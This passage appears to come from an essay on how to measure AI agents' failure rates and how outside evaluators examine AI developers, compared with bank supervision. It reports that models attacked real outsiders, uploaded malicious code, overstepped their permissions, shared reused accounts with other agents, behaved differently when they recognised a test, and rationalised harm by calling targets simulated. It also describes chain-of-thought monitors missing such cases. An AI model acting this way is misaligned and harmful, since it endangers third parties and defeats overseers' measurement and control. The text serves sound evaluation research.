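(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 clean tasks the rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, and a single failure raises the number needed:

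| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 78,000 |

An agent has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it completes 30,000 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it does so 74% of the time.

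The rule also assumes that the developer tests once. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing a clean run, meaning 30,000 tasks without a failure. A developer that starts again after each failure and reports only the clean run has a 40% chance of getting one within ten attempts.

### A quarter of invoices

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent forecasts at most one reversible exception in 1,000 tasks and one irreversible exception in 100,000. The company counts the exceptions across 10,000 tasks, which is about three months of work.

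If the forecast is correct, there will be ten reversible exceptions on average. Applying the Basel Committee's cumulative probabilities puts the start of the yellow zone at 15 exceptions and the start of the red zone at 24.

| True rate | Average count | Green (0 to 14) | Yellow (15 to 23) | Red (24 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 20 | 10.5% | 68.3% | 21.2% |
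| 3 in 1,000 | 30 | 0.1% | 11.3% | 88.6% |

This test detects excess failures more reliably than the banks' test does. A trading model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions stays in the green zone in 44% of years, while an agent with twice its stated failure rate stays there in about 10% of quarters.

Now take the log itself:

| Event in the log | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Paid the wrong amount and recovered the money | 7 |
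| Changed a supplier's record without permission, restored from backup | 4 |
| Sent a harmless email to someone outside the list | 3 |
| Tried to pay more than $5,000, and the payment system refused | 10 |
| Paid $4,800 into a fraudster's account, money lost | 1 |

The first three rows give 14 reversible exceptions, the most the green zone allows. The company grades an email with nothing confidential in it as reversible because it does no lasting damage. If the ten refused payments also count, the total is 24 and the agent is in the red zone. If all seven wrong amounts came from one supplier that had changed its invoice layout, the developer may argue that they are one fault, which would reduce the 14 to eight.

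The refused payments are the hardest to classify. The approval covers the whole system, including its payment limit, and the limit worked. But the ten attempts suggest that the AI model would overspend wherever a limit was missing. The company would do best to count these attempts separately, with their own forecast. The seven wrong amounts should still count as seven failures, since the forecast was per task, but the developer should include their common cause in its explanation.

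The lost $4,800 is weak evidence against the forecast of one irreversible exception in 100,000 tasks, because even if the forecast is right, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one in 10,000 tasks. Two would be strong evidence, because the chance of two or more is only 0.5% if the forecast is right. A quarter with no irreversible exceptions would also have shown little, since it would only put the rate below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the forecast. Confirming the forecast would take 300,000 tasks without an irreversible exception, or seven and a half years at 10,000 tasks a quarter.

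### Why longer testing does not solve it

Engineers reached this limit decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. The usual requirement for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Wide use multiplies an AI agent's failures in the same way. If companies give copies of one agent ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a thousand failures a day.

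*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is about 1.1 million years if they test one copy, and 114 years if they test 10,000 copies at once.

Driving is a less extreme case. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

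Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure had reached 289 units after 40 failures, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had reached 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Testers first find the faults that show up often, so those that remain show up rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

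AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a system much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing can work for systems that act rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts once a day needs 1.3 years of testing to meet their requirement, compared with over a million years for one that acts ten times a second. But testers must also check whether each answer was right. If a person needs five minutes to check an invoice task, checking 30,000 of them takes 2,500 hours. Checking is likely to be the bottleneck for agents, and using another AI system to do it brings back the problem of shared blind spots.

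A clean record also predicts less than people tend to assume. Someone who initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then sees n clean tasks should give only about even odds that the next n will all be clean. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

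All these figures depend on five assumptions: the tasks are independent, the system stays the same, the test resembles the job, someone notices every failure, and the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Each of these assumptions is questionable for AI agents.

### Copies that fail together

A thousand copies of one model may all misread a confusing invoice in the same way, whereas employees who misread it will do so in different ways. Anthropic reviewed four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It found that one incident consisted of four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, all of which had attacked the same company, which shared a name with the fictional target. That incident would be recorded as one failure in a count of incidents and as four in a count of runs.

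Copies can also influence one another. In AISI's test, a Mythos 5 agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and included instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The 43 runs were therefore not independent, so the 21% failure rate is less certain than a binomial calculation would imply.

Statisticians correct for groups of similar cases by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose a developer's 30,000 test tasks are 300 variations on each of 100 invoices, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 30.9, so the test is equivalent to about 970 independent tasks. If there are no failures, the test shows a failure rate below about 1 in 320, although the developer might have advertised 1 in 10,000.

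In use, the failures may also happen all at once. If 10,000 copies each do one task a day and fail independently once in 10,000 tasks, an average of one copy fails each day. If the same trigger instead makes all of them fail together on one day in 10,000, the average is the same, but a two-year record has a 93% chance of showing no failures.

### A new version every few months

A bank's record loses value when its portfolio changes, and an agent's does when the developer replaces the model underneath. AISI later built 100 simulated security challenges to see how often models would attack an outsider. The results are in Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, and they vary enormously between versions:

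| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The three OpenAI models got worse with each release, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. A supervisor who judged GPT-6 Astra by GPT-5.5's record would have been badly wrong. Judging Mythos 5.1 by Mythos 5's record might also have been wrong, because Mythos 5.1 appeared to improve, though part of that improvement may not be real.

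Littlewood and Strigini give the general reason for restarting the count. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it may be. They see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. At 1,000 tasks a day, an agent needs a month to complete 30,000, which is feasible for a version that stays in use for several months. The count for irreversible failures would hardly have started before the next version arrived.

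### Tests that do not resemble the job

A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini note that testers cannot use the rate in one environment to calculate the rate in another.

Two tests of the same models produced very different failure rates. In AISI's simulations, Claude Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. When Anthropic recreated its earlier incidents using a challenge that could only be solved outside the permitted area, both models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. The tests define failure differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a developer could have quoted either as the model's failure rate.

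Tests can also overstate how often a system would fail in ordinary use. AISI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards that ordinary customers have, and processing a company's invoices seldom involves attacking a network. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, concludes that if test scores do not predict behaviour in use, the evidence for certifying agents "will remain an open challenge".

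### Failures nobody sees

A bank soon notices a trading loss because the money is missing, but an AI agent's failure may leave no trace in anyone's accounts. AISI discovered the July incident when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the activity had gone on for about three days. AISI then searched some 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

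A count of failures can change after it is first made, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

If reviewers catch only half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean tasks support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. This correction works only if reviewers miss failures at random. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. These monitors would have missed Anthropic's worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library and 15 real systems installed it. The model had written in its reasoning that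 the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

### Systems that recognise a test

A VaR model calculates the same figure whether or not anyone is counting its failures. But recent AI models can often detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some then behave differently.

The clearest evidence that tests can understate a model's failure rate comes from experiments that edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. On these figures, a test that o3 recognised could understate its failure rate by almost half.

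Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect whether it recognizes a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic found signs of awareness in the internal calculations of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning only 0.8% of the time.

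More testing does not correct the failure estimate when an agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and never fails in those, but fails once in 1,000 tasks otherwise. As the developer runs more tests, the measured failure rate approaches 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, and the wrong estimate looks more certain.

This is why AISI would not credit the newer Claude models with better behaviour. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of the simulated runs. The later Claude models, which attacked far less, considered this much more often. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may instead have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

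Developers might want to excuse an exception because the system believed the situation was a test. Mythos 5 had described its real targets as simulated, and AISI replayed the incident to see how much that mattered. It restarted the model just before the attack, without internet access, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 mostly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Yet with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

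Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, since the invalid arguments they found all supported continuing the task. Their evidence comes from simulations and from what the model wrote, and they are cautious about the cause. The cause matters less when counting exceptions. The log will nearly always contain some evidence for the excuse, just as a bank can nearly always find some evidence that markets were unusual.

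The replays also suggest that questioning a system cannot replace counting what it does. Six of the seven models in that experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded.

Counting failures on real tasks reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, because a real invoice contains no signs of a test for the agent to recognise. But the agent has to be paying real invoices before its failures on them can be counted.

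### Why a time horizon is not a failure rate

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an agent can do by itself. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. An agent with a 20-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a person 20 hours.

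When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, but at 80% success the figure was only about 15 minutes. A simple curve through both points is

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ horizon).

If the same curve held for an agent with a 20-hour horizon, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99.99% on tasks of about seven seconds. The curve can't be trusted that far out, because nobody has tested agents on enough tasks to measure such rates. But it shows that a long horizon is little evidence of the reliability that unattended payments would need.

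The two measures also count different things. An agent that stops and reports that it can't finish fails METR's task without hurting anyone, while one that finishes by breaking into a stranger's account may pass. Exceptions are more likely in longer tasks. If each hour of work carries a 0.1% chance of one, a 20-hour task carries about a 2% chance. So an agent's time horizon can grow while its exceptions per task increase.

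### Evidence beyond the count

*Staged use* starts an agent on work where mistakes cost little. The rule of three can help decide when to move it to work where they cost more. After n tasks without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so the expected loss per task is probably below 3 ÷ n times the most that one mistake can cost. With a $500 limit on that cost, the bound is 50 cents a task after 3,000 tasks without a failure. After 30,000, the company could raise the limit to $5,000 and keep the same bound.

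Granting an agent autonomy in stages produces evidence from real work, which is why Tabassi and colleagues recommend controlled pilots and monitored trials. But evidence from a lower level can't show how the agent handles situations that arise only at a higher one. For example, a fraudster may start studying an agent only after its payment limit rises from $500 to $5,000.

*Near-miss reports* cover cases where something other than the agent's own restraint prevented the harm. Near misses are more common than accidents, so the reports accumulate faster. They can also show when a count of zero failures is misleading. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's simulations, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The two models had nearly the same count, but GPT-5.5 seems more likely than Opus 5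 to attack where attacking is easy.

Near misses can't be converted into an accident rate, because nobody knows what share of them would have become accidents. A developer will also report fewer near misses if it is penalized for reporting them.

Replaying a near miss many times can give a rough failure rate. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time. The number of replays limits the precision of this estimate. Three attacks in 25, as in AISI's strictest version, are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

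*Statistical forecasts* are meant to estimate the risk of failures too rare to have occurred yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) first estimate the probability that each of many test prompts will produce a particular bad behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. By extending that trend, the researchers could predict behaviour across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

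This forecast draws much more from the evidence than the rule of three does, because the rule uses only whether each task failed. An approver could learn from 10,000 prompts that ten million would probably include a failure. But the forecast covers only prompts like those in the sample and behaviours that someone has thought to look for. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it could not have predicted what Mythos 5 did from trends in its earlier tests.

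Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence from several sources can demonstrate higher reliability than testing alone, but not high enough for the most demanding uses. For the invoice agent, a developer could plausibly support a claim of one reversible mistake in 1,000 tasks within a quarter, but a claim about the fraudster's $4,800 would still rest mostly on judgement.

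## Who examines AI developers, and with what powers

When a system's worst failures happen too rarely to be counted, an approver needs other evidence, such as how the developer trained the system, what its internal tests found and what its engineers worry about. Someone has to go inside the company to get this evidence. Bank supervisors have kept staff inside large banks for decades. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators, on terms the companies largely set.

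### What a bank examiner can see and order

A large American bank has a team of examiners working there all year. The law lets them look into all of the bank's affairs, so they read board papers, loan files and internal audit reports, ask for data on any portfolio, and question staff at every level. The bank can't choose its examiners, confine them to one topic, or end an inquiry that is going badly. National banks pay fees for their supervision, but the OCC sets the fees and assigns the examiners.

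If the examiners find a weakness, the response can escalate:

- They write it up as a finding, which the bank has to fix by a deadline.
- They lower the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). A poor rating can block mergers and other expansion.
- The supervisor orders the bank to stop a practice, raise capital or limit its growth, and can fine it.
- The supervisor removes executives or bars them from banking.
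- The authority that licensed the bank closes it.

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025. The limit gave the bank's managers a strong reason to fix the problem, while the bank stayed open and customers kept their accounts.

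In 1991 Congress reduced supervisors' discretion over when to close a failing bank, after they had let many insolvent savings banks keep operating in the 1980s. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, the authorities generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or document why another course is better.

Bank examiners work almost entirely in private. Their reports and ratings are confidential by law, and the bank may not publish them, partly because news of a bad rating could set off a bank run. Outsiders can't check an examiner's judgement, so they rely on the supervisor's power to make the bank act on it.

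### How supervision weakens

Examiners had most of these powers before 2008 and made little use of them. In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why. Beim based his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) largely on interviews with New York Fed staff.

Part of the trouble was that examiners depended on banks for information. They had a legal right to it, but a bank could respond slowly and provide only what was literally requested. Examiners who dealt with a bank every day needed its cooperation, which they could lose by pressing too hard. Many became deferential, and one employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Examiners also tended to trust large banks to control their own risks.

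The New York Fed's culture made this worse. Staff hesitated to give an opinion before they knew what their superiors thought, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring more specialists who were able and willing to challenge a bank.

The New York Fed later hired Carmen Segarra as a specialist and assigned her to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months but denied that the finding was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But in 2014, ProPublica and *This American Life* published recordings she had made, in which her colleagues sound much like the deferential examiners Beim had described.

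Supervisors may also see a problem and act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had criticised how the bank managed its liquidity and interest-rate risk, but had not forced it to fix the problems in time.

An AI evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill faces the same pressures as Beim's examiners but has no legal right to fall back on.

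### The rating agencies

Credit rating agencies were in an even weaker position, because the companies they judged chose and paid them. Before 2008, a bank that wanted to sell mortgage securities could show the deal to several agencies, compare their preliminary opinions and hire the most lenient. An agency that insisted on a safer structure could lose the fee.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees can't fully explain these poor ratings, since UBS made the same mistake with its own money. Honest error can't fully explain them either, because the finance professors Griffin and Tang found in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) that a leading agency had often approved larger AAA slices than its own model supported.

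In May 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to new deals. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it, so issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

Some lenders could choose their supervisor. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, changed its legal form and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

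### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to resident examination. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

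METR's researchers have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian-language report based on a TechCrunch story. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

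OpenAI had promised something similar. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-like access for independent evaluators. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, are narrower. They involve four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developer. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
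- METR plans to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and models that game their rewards.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal calculations of AI models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

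| | Access | Independence | Publication | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident bank examiners | The whole bank, by law | The supervisor assigns them | Findings are confidential | The supervisor can limit, fine or close the bank |
| METR at Anthropic | Tools like those of the company's risk teams | Anthropic chose METR | METR publishes, with limited redactions | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | OpenAI chose Apollo and agreed the scope | Two reports, with possible redactions | None |
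| METR at OpenAI | Samples and records from one training run | METR sets priorities within that run | METR publishes, with possible redactions | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff | One report, covering released models only | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models in training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Goodfire publishes lessons | None |
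| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | A public body | The institute publishes | None |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that may one day sell itself to the company it evaluates is in an awkward position.

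The government institutes have a better claim to independence, because developers neither choose nor pay them. But the British institute, AISI, still gets its access through agreements with developers, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has done the same. Governments also draw on the same few specialists as the companies. METR lists AISI as a partner and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for AI models. These public bodies may therefore miss the same problems that METR misses.

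### What the OpenAI terms allow

The restrictions matter most when an evaluator learns something by talking to staff. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may consult. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Even then, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

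Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a safety monitor for a week because it slowed training. Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said. A bank examiner who heard the same thing could demand the logs.

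Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its team can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI supplies the computing power but does not pay for the work. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

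The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its team will have access to at least one. Outside checks already tend to miss such models. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. This gives Transluce access to the board much like an internal auditor's, which is more useful than a public report if the committee is willing to overrule management.

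Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. She points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators about anything the evaluators missed.

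OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The developers also reasonably worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Bank supervisors also hold secrets, but under confidentiality laws that don't cover private evaluators.

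EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo had said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive result.

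Apollo had hoped to learn whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Access to one part of one model's training might answer the first question for that part, but it does little to answer the other three.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

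METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what an embedded evaluator can do. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If AI systems improve their successors quickly enough, a developer's safety tests and safeguards may fall behind.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

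METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests:

| Way of estimating | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
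| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

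METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but it is very unsure of that figure. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It doesn't think AI can yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

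### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public in this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but couldn't describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check the index but have to trust METR about much of the rest.

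Redactions had been much less of a problem a year earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonprofit METR described Anthropic's redactions as relatively small and on balance justified. Anthropic also fixed many of the faults METR found in drafts, and METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three before publication.

Evidence about the speed of a developer's research is also evidence about its methods, which competitors want. As AI speeds up development, the evidence that matters most to outsiders will often be the most commercially valuable. Bank supervisors also need to see information that banks want kept secret, but they can act on it without publishing it. METR can only publish, so every redaction reduces its influence.

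Anthropic also controlled part of the scope of METR's work. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A bank could not end an examiner's inquiry this way. METR notes that criticising redactions may affect its future access to companies, which is the kind of dependence Beim found at the New York Fed.

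### A correction to Anthropic's own report

METR's access was most useful for checking Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report acknowledging that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

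METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which was indistinguishable from 2 given the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read the private version could know how close the figure was to two.

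The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). She read the evidence and the policy as meaning that Anthropic had crossed it.

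On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests METR's report had an effect, although Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion. By relying on expectations, Anthropic avoided conceding that its August report had been wrong. Neither METR nor anyone else outside the company had the authority to settle the point.

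METR had raised a related problem in May, when its review of Anthropic's February report found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do research entirely by itself, which is roughly the situation METR reported six months later.

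### The argument over independence

Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank supervision, thinks the comparison with banking fails on enforcement. In the CNBC story retold by 凤凰网科技, she argues that examiners who can stop a business line, force out managers or close a bank differ fundamentally from evaluators who can only investigate and report. She says that if a developer picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their findings, they look much like an internal compliance department, which a company can set up without government help.

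Hill's further objection, which may be harder to meet, is that bank examiners apply a detailed body of law, while AI evaluators have no agreed rules on what a developer may not do or what must follow from a serious finding. Even if Congress gave METR's team the power to halt a training run, the team would have to decide for itself what justified using it. Hill also concedes that bank supervision has often failed, that examiners grow too close to banks, and that the costs of supervision favour large firms over small competitors.

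Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits at the University of California, Berkeley, worries more about who the evaluators are. She describes suspicions of financial, ideological and personal ties between METR and the leading developers, and notes that METR hires from them and has almost no obligation to rotate. The writer SE Gyges also questions METR's independence.

People move between AI developers and the organizations that assess them. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic researcher, had recently joined METR to work on embedded assessments. During the assessment at Anthropic, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Banking has had the same problem, and American law bars a large bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after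 leaving the supervisory agency. OpenAI's agreements also include cooling-off periods, though a private contract is easier to change than a law.

Money seems a smaller problem for METR than it was for the rating agencies. It had raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August, and it doesn't charge Anthropic a fee. But it needs access to developers' models. An evaluator that offends a leading developer may lose the chance to study the most advanced models at all, whereas a rating agency that offended an issuer lost only one fee.

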